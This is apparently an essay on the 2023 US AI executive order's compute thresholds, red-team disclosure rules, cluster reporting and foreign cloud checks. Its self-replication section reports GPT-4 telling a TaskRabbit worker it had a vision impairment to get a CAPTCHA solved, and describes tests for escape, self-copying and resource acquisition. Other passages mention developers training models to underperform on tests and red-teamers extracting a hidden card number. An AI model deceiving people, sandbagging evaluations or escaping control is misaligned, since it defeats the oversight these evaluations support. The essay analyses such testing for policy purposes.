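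The April compute figure was instead 10^27 "bit operations", a unit Matheny did not define. The chip export controls of October 2022 had measured a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it used. If he meant something similar, a developer using 16-bit numbers would reach 10^27 bit operations after about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, and one using 8-bit numbers after 1.25 × 10^26. The June figure would then be much the same threshold in a more familiar unit.

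The same three April figures appear in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned and undated memo whose references place it in the spring of 2023. It calls 10^27 bit operations "just beyond the current frontier". It also cites the US Code provision for section 705 of the Defense Production Act as a way to make companies report their hardware and perhaps their training, and calls this a "novel, though credible" use of the law. One sentence, on AI hastening the spread of bioweapons, cyberweapons and other threats, also appears almost word for word in Alstott's testimony. Someone at RAND may have written the memo, or Alstott may have borrowed from it. Nothing in the memo establishes who wrote it or whether anyone at the White House received it.

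Alstott may have been recommending in September something that was already in the draft. That explanation is much weaker for April, when there was no known draft. A common origin is still possible. Ben Buchanan, Matheny's former White House colleague, was already convinced that compute was important and might have arrived at a reporting threshold without reading anything RAND published.

The order's reporting scheme is close to the one Matheny had twice described to Congress, even if he wrote none of the order. But his testimony does not explain the whole definition. Neither he nor Alstott mentioned deception by AI systems in their 2023 testimony, so the third example in 3(k) came from somewhere else, possibly RAND's unpublished drafts or safety researchers at the companies.

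### How much the matching number proves

Like RAND, *Frontier AI Regulation* used the figure. The paper appeared two weeks after Matheny's June testimony and suggested 10^26 as an example of a threshold above which a foundation model might be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues said they had no definite recommendation. They liked a compute threshold because it is simple, developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, and anyone who can afford that much computing can also afford to comply. They thought no broadly capable model of the time had sufficiently dangerous abilities, so they suggested exempting everything below the threshold.

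Anyone with that aim would probably have chosen 10^26, because it was the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute. The White House already had the same aim in the voluntary commitments, which referred to models more powerful than any then available. A government engineer asked to turn that phrase into a number could have reached 10^26 without help. Biden had also asked his cabinet to study how to classify the power of new models, though the White House doesn't seem to have published the results. The matching figure is therefore weaker evidence of the advocates' influence than the matching structure of the reports.

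Biden could have chosen a stricter threshold than RAND's 10^26, which exempted every existing model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published in the same month as the order, suggested that checks on cloud customers could start at the compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2. The European Union later set its threshold at 10^25, which covered GPT-4. If Biden had done the same, OpenAI would have had to report on a model it was already selling.

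Without RAND, the White House might have set a lower threshold, or it might have kept the commitments' loose comparison with existing models and left Commerce to set a number. RAND's advice to require reports before training was probably a more important contribution than the exact figure. Once officials had accepted that advice, they needed a test that worked before training, and compute was the obvious candidate.

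### The argument over compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in detail against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that no government had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a larger or smaller number. This is true of the order, which does not explain its figures.

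California state senator Scott Wiener later gave a reason for using the same threshold in a bill. In a letter quoted by ABC News, he said the threshold excluded models that testers had already checked for highly hazardous abilities. This explains why a regulator would set the threshold above existing models, but not why danger should begin at 10^26.

Hooker mainly argues that compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do, because better data, better training methods and improvements made after pretraining let developers get more capability from less compute. Her examples include Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. But a small model can take more compute to train than its size suggests, because its developer can train it on far more text. So these examples are better evidence against 3(k)'s requirement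 of tens of billions of parameters than against the 10^26 threshold. A very capable model with 8 billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition however much compute its developer had used.

Her argument about prediction is stronger. Larger training runs reliably reduce a model's average error, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, a regulator in 2023 could not have known which dangerous ability would appear at 10^26 operations.

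Hooker also objected to the priorities behind the figure. Larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private information from their training data, but these problems appear in models far below 10^26. The threshold covered none of the models people were using. The order dealt with discrimination and privacy in other sections, so the objection is partly about which risks received binding rules.

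Defenders of the thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect measure. Heim, who was at the Centre for the Governance of AI when he wrote his article, says a threshold should trigger further scrutiny but should not by itself decide how to regulate a model. How accurate the threshold must be depends on the consequences of crossing it. Under the order, the consequence was a reporting requirement, even for a harmless model. According to ABC News, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model that could cure cancer needed 10^26 operations. Under Section 4.2, its developer would have had to report to the Commerce Department but could have continued working on the model.

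The opposite mistake is more serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold could go unreported. Regulators could instead test what models can do, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several problems with relying on tests alone. Testers need a finished model, and different testers can reach different conclusions. They may find a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that one is absent. A developer might also train its model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Compute is a cruder measure, but a company can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check the estimate against the chip-hours it has billed. The article recommends using compute to choose which models to test.

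That is a good defense of what the White House did in 2023, but it does not show that a fixed number would stay useful. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. At that rate, a developer in the spring of 2026 could have used only 10^25 operations to match a 2023 model trained with 10^26. Improvements made after pretraining can add the equivalent of another fivefold or greater increase in compute, which would have been enough to lift a model with GPT-4's compute to the threshold.

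The order let Commerce update its figures regularly, but there were reasonable arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more and smaller developers would cross it. Evidence that models above the threshold are safe is another reason to raise it. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests. Hooker preferred one that adjusts each year to cover a fixed share of new models, combined with other measures of risk.

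Some in the safety community wanted a much lower threshold. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established safety group, explains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. The limit is that low partly because of progress in algorithms. GPT-4 would have been about 20 times over it. The gap between MIRI's figure and RAND's shows that people in the safety community can share a concern and still disagree widely about where to set a threshold.

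### Reasoning models and computing after training

A newer problem comes from inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A developer can improve a model's results without more training by letting it work through a problem at length, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this "threatens to break" the whole approach, since a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. He expects people to use the extra computing first for a small number of important tasks, because of the cost. He also notes that many of the techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of computing.

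Regulators could also count the computing used for inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests requiring cloud companies to track when a customer's use of a model passes a set amount. It acknowledges this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what the customer was doing. A training run on thousands of chips is also easier to notice than the same amount of computing spread over many users and months.

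Governments had not solved this by late 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that all depend on training compute and none imposes duties tied to inference. It cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The law firm Cravath (2026) argued that more efficient training could make compute-based legal definitions unsustainable.

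Even so, *Beyond Training* considers training compute a useful first screen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats it as an initial measure for finding models that need closer study. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long such a screen remains useful once capable models can be trained with less compute than the threshold. The order's threshold was adequate for notifying the government of the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025. It was never a reliable way to identify dangerous models, and it has become less reliable with each improvement in efficiency.

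### The threshold since 2023

Heim knew of no model above 10^26 in April 2024, although one appeared to have passed the biological threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 by April 2025, and about 30 had passed 10^25. The first above 10^26 was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. So it seems that no company released a model above 10^26 while the order was in force, though some were probably training one.

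The number of models above the threshold should now grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 45 and 148 of them by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. By its median estimates, a moving threshold that covered any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models. The fixed threshold covered no existing models when it was set, but it may eventually cover dozens that are well behind the frontier.

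Policymakers have kept using the 10^26 threshold anyway. The Biden administration reused it in January 2025 for export controls on model weights, and in July *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called it a standard for additional scrutiny. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, use it to define the models they cover. Wiener's earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied the threshold only to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, that condition would have exempted smaller developers even after their models passed 10^26.

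## Disclosure of red-team results

Clause (C) of Section 4.2(a)(i) required developers of dual-use foundation models to disclose the results of any red-teaming they did, but it did not require them to do any. Reports on training plans and weight security alone would have left officials with little idea of what a model could do.

### What clause (C) required

The White House text required companies to report how "any developed" model performed in relevant red-team tests that followed NIST guidance. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results. The word "developed" meant the duty began only once a model existed, whereas clause (A) also covered plans.

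Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write the guidance, but Commerce had to start collecting reports by 28 January. The drafters covered the gap with an interim list. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorists, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them
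- the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation

The interim list reads like a late addition. The sentence that introduces it oddly includes test results in the description of safety measures, then repeats the requirement to disclose those measures.

The duty covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons could truthfully have reported that it had no results. Section 4.2 also did not set a safety standard that models had to meet. It would have allowed a company to report that its model gave novices dangerous help with pathogens and then release it.

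Some people described the clause as stronger than it was. In the week of the signing, the law firm Covington wrote that the order "requires red-teaming". When the reporting began, Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar", according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). But clause (C) set no such bar and no deadline tied to a model's release. Under the quarterly schedule that BIS later proposed, a company that tested and released a model in late April could have waited until after 15 July to answer questions about it.

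Requiring companies to disclose test results without requiring them to run tests can discourage testing, because a company that looks for dangerous abilities might find something it has to report. The risk of discouraging testing was probably small in 2023, since the main companies had promised in July to test their models and the government had to keep their answers confidential. Companies would also have found it awkward to tell the Commerce Department that they had not checked for dangerous abilities.

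The link to NIST created another weakness. Once the guidance existed, the clause would cover tests based on it, but following the guidance was voluntary, so a company that used its own methods could have argued that its results fell outside the clause. BIS's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), avoided this problem by asking for the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" without mentioning NIST's guidance.

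### The general definition of red-teaming

Section 3(d) defines red-teaming much more broadly than the interim list would suggest, as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", undesirable behavior and risks from misuse. Testing whether a chatbot ranks job applicants by race counts as red-teaming under this definition, as does asking it how to grow anthrax. Under the interim list, companies would have reported only the anthrax results to the government.

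The core of the order's definition of red-teaming can be traced to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could back up claims that their systems are safe. The report described a red-team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organization, or technical system". It added that dedicated "red teams" often do the work, a phrase that appears nearly unchanged in the order. The match is too close to be a coincidence. OpenAI quoted the 2020 definition in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) seven months before the order was signed, so the drafters could have found it there.

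The 2020 report recommended that AI developers run these exercises and share what they learned. Other papers on AI risk made similar suggestions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises on AI-assisted hacking, but left open whether they could find most of the serious vulnerabilities or whether there were too many ways to attack. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called for a community of AI red-teamers who would share experience across organizations, and suggested that an independent third party could do the testing to ease antitrust concerns. By 2021 a growing number of AI developers had their own red teams. The policy writers contributed the idea that outsiders should expect red-teaming of every developer.

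The word "discriminatory", which does not come from the 2020 definition, fits OSTP's civil-rights work and a project the White House was supporting while its staff worked on the order. In May 2023, on the day of the meeting with the four chief executives, the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to public testing at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. It named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's Risk Management Framework as the standards for judging the models.

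That August, about 2,200 people at DEF CON took turns of up to 50 minutes trying to get chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to reveal a hidden credit card number, make false claims or repeat stereotypes. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by the algorithmic-bias researcher Rumman Chowdhury, helped organize the event.

A crowd is good at finding insulting or false answers because most people can recognize them, but judging whether advice about a pathogen would work in a laboratory takes specialists and far longer than 50 minutes. DEF CON is therefore a plausible influence on the general definition but an unlikely source for the interim list. It at least shows that the White House already thought of red-teaming as a test for bias as well as for security flaws.

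The word "discriminatory" might have entered the definition even without the civil-rights staff. OpenAI had recruited experts in fairness, chemistry, nuclear risks and cybersecurity to test GPT-4, and had reported that the model reproduced demeaning stereotypes. A drafter who took the definition from OpenAI's report would have found bias testing there too.

### How the interim list follows the July promises

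The interim list resembles the red-teaming promise in the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The White House document names five areas that deserve "significant attention", and the order lists four of them in the same sequence.

| July 2023 promise | Interim list in the order | What OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 had found |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks, including lower barriers to weapons | Biological weapons only, and only in the hands of non-state actors | Answers were often vague, impractical or wrong |
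| Help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Nearly the same | The model could explain some vulnerabilities but was poor at building exploits |
| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events | With added tools, it found chemicals that a user could buy |
| Models making copies of themselves | Self-replication or propagation | Early versions were ineffective at it |
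| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Absent | The model reinforced stereotypes |

The interim list matches the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model less closely. It omits the definition's references to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and to deception by the model itself. The two passages would presumably agree better if one person had planned them together. More likely, someone adapted the interim list from the July document, which officials had already negotiated with the companies that would have to report.

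The phrase about "real or virtual events" is hard to interpret. Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that books a flight. The drafters may have borrowed from the statutory definition of AI in Section 3(b), which refers to decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives a better idea of the concern, which was that a model could act through other software as well as answer questions. A tester connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Starting from a leukemia drug, the tester used this system to find purchasable alternatives, and OpenAI warned that someone could do the same for dangerous compounds.

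The narrowing to biological weapons is weak evidence about who chose the wording. AI safety researchers worried most about pandemics, because a pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims, but so did biodefense officials who had no connection to those researchers.

The legal basis of Section 4.2 explains the removal of bias and discrimination more convincingly than a victory for safety advocates over civil-rights advocates does. The section relied on the Defense Production Act, and White House lawyers would have struggled to explain why the national defense required reporting on stereotypes, whereas weapons and hacking were much easier to justify.

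The removal might also have been temporary. Section 3(d)'s broad definition would have applied to any tests NIST's guidance described. BIS copied that definition into its proposed regulation, including the words about discriminatory outputs, and mentioned the four interim subjects only in its explanation of the rule. The permanent reports could therefore have covered discrimination, though including it would have given a company a stronger argument in court.

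### Self-replication as a test category

The interim list's most unusual subject, self-replication, came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and gave ARC access to early versions before the public release in March 2023. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

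Its researchers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They looked at whether this system, with a little money and access to cloud computing, could earn more money, copy itself and become more robust. The tasks included sending a deceptive email to a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online.

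In the best-known example, GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that a researcher was prompting the model and had supplied the resources, and that ARC's full account shows heavy human assistance.

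ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that the finding was preliminary, because ARC had not fine-tuned the model for the task or seen the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. ARC was also working with Anthropic on Claude. Beth Barnes, who led the testing, wrote that current systems were not yet capable enough to pose very large risks but that this could change quickly.

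In May 2023 the idea appeared in a broader proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. One was "self-proliferation", which included escaping from the system where a model runs, earning money and using it to buy cloud computing. Christiano and the paper's other contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several research institutes. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later described ARC's methods for testing whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges.

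The July commitments refer to models making copies of *themselves*, which is a concern about losing control of the model. ARC appears to have been the first to turn that concern into a test that a company used before releasing a major product. Self-replicating software is an older idea. OpenAI's footnote mentions the Morris worm, a program that spread itself between computers in 1988, and a cybersecurity specialist would use the order's word "propagation". But someone worried about ordinary worms would ask whether a model can write one, and the interim list's item on software exploits would largely cover that.

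It isn't clear who put self-replication into the July commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with ARC and were negotiating with the White House, so either could have suggested it. Officials could also have read about it in OpenAI's published report. Either way, the test came from the AI safety community.

The White House used that community's ideas selectively in the interim list. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests for deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning, AI development and awareness of being under test, but the list includes none of these. They suggested that regulation could set a minimum testing period before release, and that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs. The order adopted only the mildest part of their scheme, which was to keep the government informed.

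### NIST's guidance and the companies' reports

CDO Magazine reported that when Commerce began its survey in January 2024, companies had agreed on categories of tests but had no common standard for running them. Two companies could both say that their models gave little help with biological weapons, even if one had tested for a day and the other for three months.

NIST published two main documents in July 2024. The first, a generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework, lists twelve risks, including information about weapons, cybersecurity and harmful bias, but not self-replication. The second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was a draft from the AI Safety Institute, which took over much of the testing work. It dealt with people who use models to do harm, so, like the first, it was a better guide to testing for weapons and hacking than for loss of control.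 It was still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* asked that outside testers have enough access, independence and resources, and that developers decide in advance how they would respond to dangerous abilities, including autonomy. METR, the organization that grew out of ARC's testing team, asked NIST for more guidance on "capability elicitation", or working hard enough to find out what a model can really do. In ARC's first test, for example, further training on the task might have produced a different result.

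NIST's documents don't seem to have ended the interim period. BIS was still describing the same four subjects in September 2024, two months after NIST released the documents. Perhaps officials did not think a draft counted as the guidance the order required, or perhaps they found the list useful.

The government has said very little about what companies submitted. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* says developers of the most powerful systems reported the results of their red-team tests. It doesn't name the companies or the models, or say whether any result worried officials.

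It is also unclear which models those results described. Few if any models had reached the reporting threshold, so clause (C) should have produced very little in its first year. The survey may have asked for more than the order required. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model". Companies may also have volunteered results for smaller models that they had already tested and described in public.

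Those public descriptions are the best available guide to what the reports may have contained. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that the model failed all 100 attempts at tasks involving replication, although it completed some of the steps. Officials could have learned that without a survey, so the confidential reports would have been more useful if they included details that companies leave out of public documents, such as failed safeguards or the exact methods used.

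Safety groups doubted that the proposed rule would make companies disclose those details. The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked BIS to require raw data, anomalous results and anonymized profiles of the testers. It also wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior within a week of discovering it, instead of in the next quarterly report. BIS had not adopted any of this when the order's revocation stopped work on the rule.

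### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing outlasted compulsory disclosure. By late 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the AI Safety Institute examine new models before release. At CSIS that December, Buchanan called the arrangement "100 percent voluntary". He said the companies' employees knew their models well but often lacked expertise in biology, and welcomed help from specialists at the Energy and Defense departments.

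The agreements let officials test a model themselves before its public release, whereas clause (C) gave them only the company's account of its own tests. However, a company could refuse to sign an agreement or withdraw from one.

The agreements did not depend on the order, and the testing body continued under the next administration as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman 2026). CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

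By then the government was more interested in hacking and other immediate threats to national security than in the broader worries of 2023. Goldman also reported doubts about whether CAISI had enough money and authority. In January 2026, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it, but a conservative think tank considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. Chowdhury, who had helped run the DEF CON event, feared that evaluations could become a political tool. Others pointed out that the government still relied on the cooperation of the companies it was checking.

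### Whether the White House would have asked anyway

The administration would very likely have required some disclosure of safety tests even without RAND. It had presented the companies' July promises as a step toward binding rules, and when the White House announced in September that more companies had joined, it said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action". The companies had already promised to publish results, so requiring them to send those results to the government was a small change.

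Without the AI safety community, the duty would have been less certain but still more likely than not. Companies were testing their models to avoid embarrassment and protect their customers, and Biden and Reed wanted to know that products were safe before people used them. The duty might have been more like the testing at DEF CON, with reports on false information, bias and leaks of private data, but the lawyers would then have had more trouble fitting it under the Act.

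National security officials would almost certainly have asked for red-team results on biological weapons and software exploits even without advice from people who feared losing control of AI. Three days after the July announcement, Caleb Withers of CNAS (2023), a mainstream security think tank, welcomed outside testing because of evidence that models could help people make chemical weapons and find flaws in software. His argument did not depend on AI escaping human control. It is less certain that officials would have asked about tool use, but OpenAI's chemistry experiment gave them a good reason to.

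The order probably would not have included self-replication without the safety community. No other part of the administration seems to have been asking for it, and NIST left it out of its own list of generative AI risks. Its inclusion is some of the clearest evidence of that community's influence on the frontier-model provisions, but it is poor evidence of RAND's influence. The White House had published the same item in July, after negotiating with companies whose staff already knew ARC's work, so it could have copied all four subjects into the order without reading RAND's drafts.

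## Computing clusters and foreign cloud customers

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of the order required owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the Commerce Department, and Sections 4.2(c) and (d) dealt with American cloud companies that rent computing power to foreigners. Both would have helped the government learn who had enough chips to train a frontier model, and Jeff Alstott of RAND had combined them in one recommendation to the Senate. But the cloud provisions extended an order that President Trump signed the day before Biden took office, while cluster reporting had no such predecessor.

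### The cluster threshold in chips

A computing cluster is a group of machines wired together to work on one task. The executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty covered individuals and "other organizations or entities" as well as companies, so a university with a large enough cluster would have had to report it.

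Until Commerce set its own conditions, a cluster counted only if all its machines were in a single data center, with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second connecting them directly or through one another. It also needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The network condition makes sense because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, so a data center with slow links might have the same computing capacity and still be poorly suited to training.

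Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the standard format for training at the time. A cluster therefore needed about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would have been enough by that measure. The order did not specify a format, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the duty did not apply.

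A cluster at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount that triggered the order's reporting requirement for models. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of the maximum speed, the share Jack Clark assumed in his cost estimate, the same run would take 29 days.

The cluster threshold was much harder to reach than the model threshold. A developer using 8-bit numbers could have trained a reportable model in about five months on 10,000 H100s, a cluster with a fifth of the reportable capacity. The developer would have had to report the training run, but nobody would have had to report the cluster.

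### RAND's proposals for tracking hardware

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, raised the oversight of hardware with the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023, nearly eight months before the signing. Matheny (2023) listed eight actions for national security organizations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. The fourth was to identify the high-performance hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure "that can be stolen or subverted", and so to consider requirements for tracking where it goes and what people use it for.

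He gave no threshold and did not say who would do the tracking. The idea was also broader than cluster reporting. Tracking chips from one owner to the next could reveal smuggling, or a buyer building up a large stock through small purchases, and asking how the chips are used goes beyond asking for a cluster's location and capacity. The March testimony shows that RAND was thinking about hardware before officials told reporters they were preparing executive orders, but it is not an early version of Section 4.2(a)(ii).

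His June proposal that companies report large clusters, with 1,000 AI chips as an example threshold, is closer to the order. In September, Alstott suggested a threshold of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The table compares these figures with the order's, assuming that all the chips are H100s using 16-bit numbers.

| Proposal | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations at full speed | Time at 40 percent of full speed |
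|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June 2023 | 1,000 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10,000 | 116 days | 9.5 months |
| The order, October 2023 | about 100,000 | 11.6 days | 29 days |

A cluster the size of Matheny's example would take eight years to perform the 10^26 operations he suggested for models, longer than anyone would spend on a training run. Alstott's figure is much more consistent with that number, because a cluster of that size could train such a model within a year. The order's threshold was about ten times Alstott's figure and covered only the very largest clusters.

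The White House did not explain the increase. Officials may have wanted to spare universities and ordinary data centers, or the companies may have objected to a lower figure. RAND raised its own figure tenfold between June and September, perhaps because its staff had learned what officials would accept, or perhaps just because they had noticed the first number was too low. RAND's public testimony and the order both call for owners of large clusters to report them, but the order's cluster threshold, unlike its model threshold, does not match a figure in the testimony.

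Alstott also wanted operators of large clusters to maintain adequate cybersecurity and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on the clusters. Section 4.2(a)(ii) included neither requirement.

### The survey and the proposed cluster rule

The Commerce Department's BIS tried to meet all the requirements of Section 4.2(a) with its January 2024 survey, but the Federal Register describes the recipients as current or prospective model developers. A company that only rented out its cluster might not have received the survey. This gap was probably small, because the biggest cloud companies were also developing models.

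BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 would have closed this gap by requiring cluster owners to report quarterly, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but counted only clusters with networks of 300 gigabits per second or faster. H100 clusters commonly used 400-gigabit links, so the change would mainly have excluded data centers built for other work.

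The legal case for these reports was stronger than for most of Section 4.2(a). The Defense Production Act let BIS study what American industry could produce, and BIS said in the Federal Register notice that the government needed to know how many companies had the hardware to develop frontier models. Counting clusters for that purpose is similar to counting shipyards. But BIS never finished the rule, and no later federal rule seems to have required American owners to report their domestic clusters.

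### Trump's order on foreign cloud customers

Trump issued *Executive Order 13984* on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It concerned hackers who rented servers from American companies. When officials tried to trace them through the courts, the hackers had often already moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on, made the hackers even harder to identify.

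Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) described the order as a response to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected a company's software and targeted government agencies. Trump's national security adviser said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) that the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order does not mention AI.

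Executive Order 13984, signed in January 2021, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would have to record each customer's name, national identification number, address, means of payment and contact details, along with the IP address and time of each log-in. Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in countries that hackers used heavily.

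Biden's order reused much of Trump's 2021 order, including its definitions of a foreign person and a cloud provider. Section 4.2(d) required American companies to make sure their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. Its list of records follows the 2021 list almost item by item, including the same parenthesis about credit card numbers and virtual currency wallets. The only clear omission is the national identification number. Trump's order clearly influenced Biden's, since it was published earlier and Biden's order cites it.

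Trump's order and the cloud provisions of Biden's were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, while cluster reporting was based on the Defense Production Act. Both sets of cloud rules invoked an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015, according to Biden's letter to Congress in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By 2023, presidents of both parties had used that emergency against foreign hackers.

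### Reports of foreign training runs

The new part, Section 4.2(c), would require a cloud company to tell Commerce when a foreign customer rented its machines to train a large AI model that might help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The company would identify the customer and confirm that the training run existed. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information to their American supplier, which would pass it on to Commerce.

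The phrase about cyber activity tied the reports to the emergency, but the default test in the White House text was based on computing power, not hacking ability. A model qualified only if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A training run by a foreign company that rented 10,000 H100s for five months could therefore have gone unreported, although an American developer would have had to report the same run under Section 4.2(a). The drafters also left out the lower threshold for models trained on biological data, which would have been hard to connect to cyberattacks.

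Trump's order would have required checks on every foreign customer, however little they rented. Alstott wanted checks on anyone, American or foreign, who used enough computing power to be training a powerful AI. Section 4.2(c) applied only to foreign customers who were training a very large model.

Officials who had worked on the 2022 chip controls had reason to want such reports, because a Chinese company that could rent advanced chips over the internet had less need to own them.

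Section 4.2(c) was poorly targeted, though, as a measure against Chinese companies. It would have covered a French company training a model on American servers as well as a Chinese one. The definitions borrowed from Trump's order also counted any company organized under American law as a US person, so a Chinese firm could have trained its model through a Delaware subsidiary, and the cloud company would have had no clear duty to report it.

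### The proposed cloud rule of January 2024

Commerce missed Trump's deadline. In September 2021 it published only an advance notice asking how it should write the rules, which drew 21 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024, three years after Trump's order and one day after the 90-day deadline in Biden's. The dates suggest that Biden's AI order sped up a slow-moving rule, although Commerce may already have nearly finished its work.

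The identity checks would have reached far beyond AI, applying to any service that rented out processing, storage or networks, including free trials. BIS estimated that they would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, with the higher figure including every telecommunications reseller in the country. Each firm would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from all its customers, but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. If a customer was a company, the firm would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or exercised substantial control over it. BIS estimated that designing such a program would take 80 hours of a manager's time and cost each firm $9,440.

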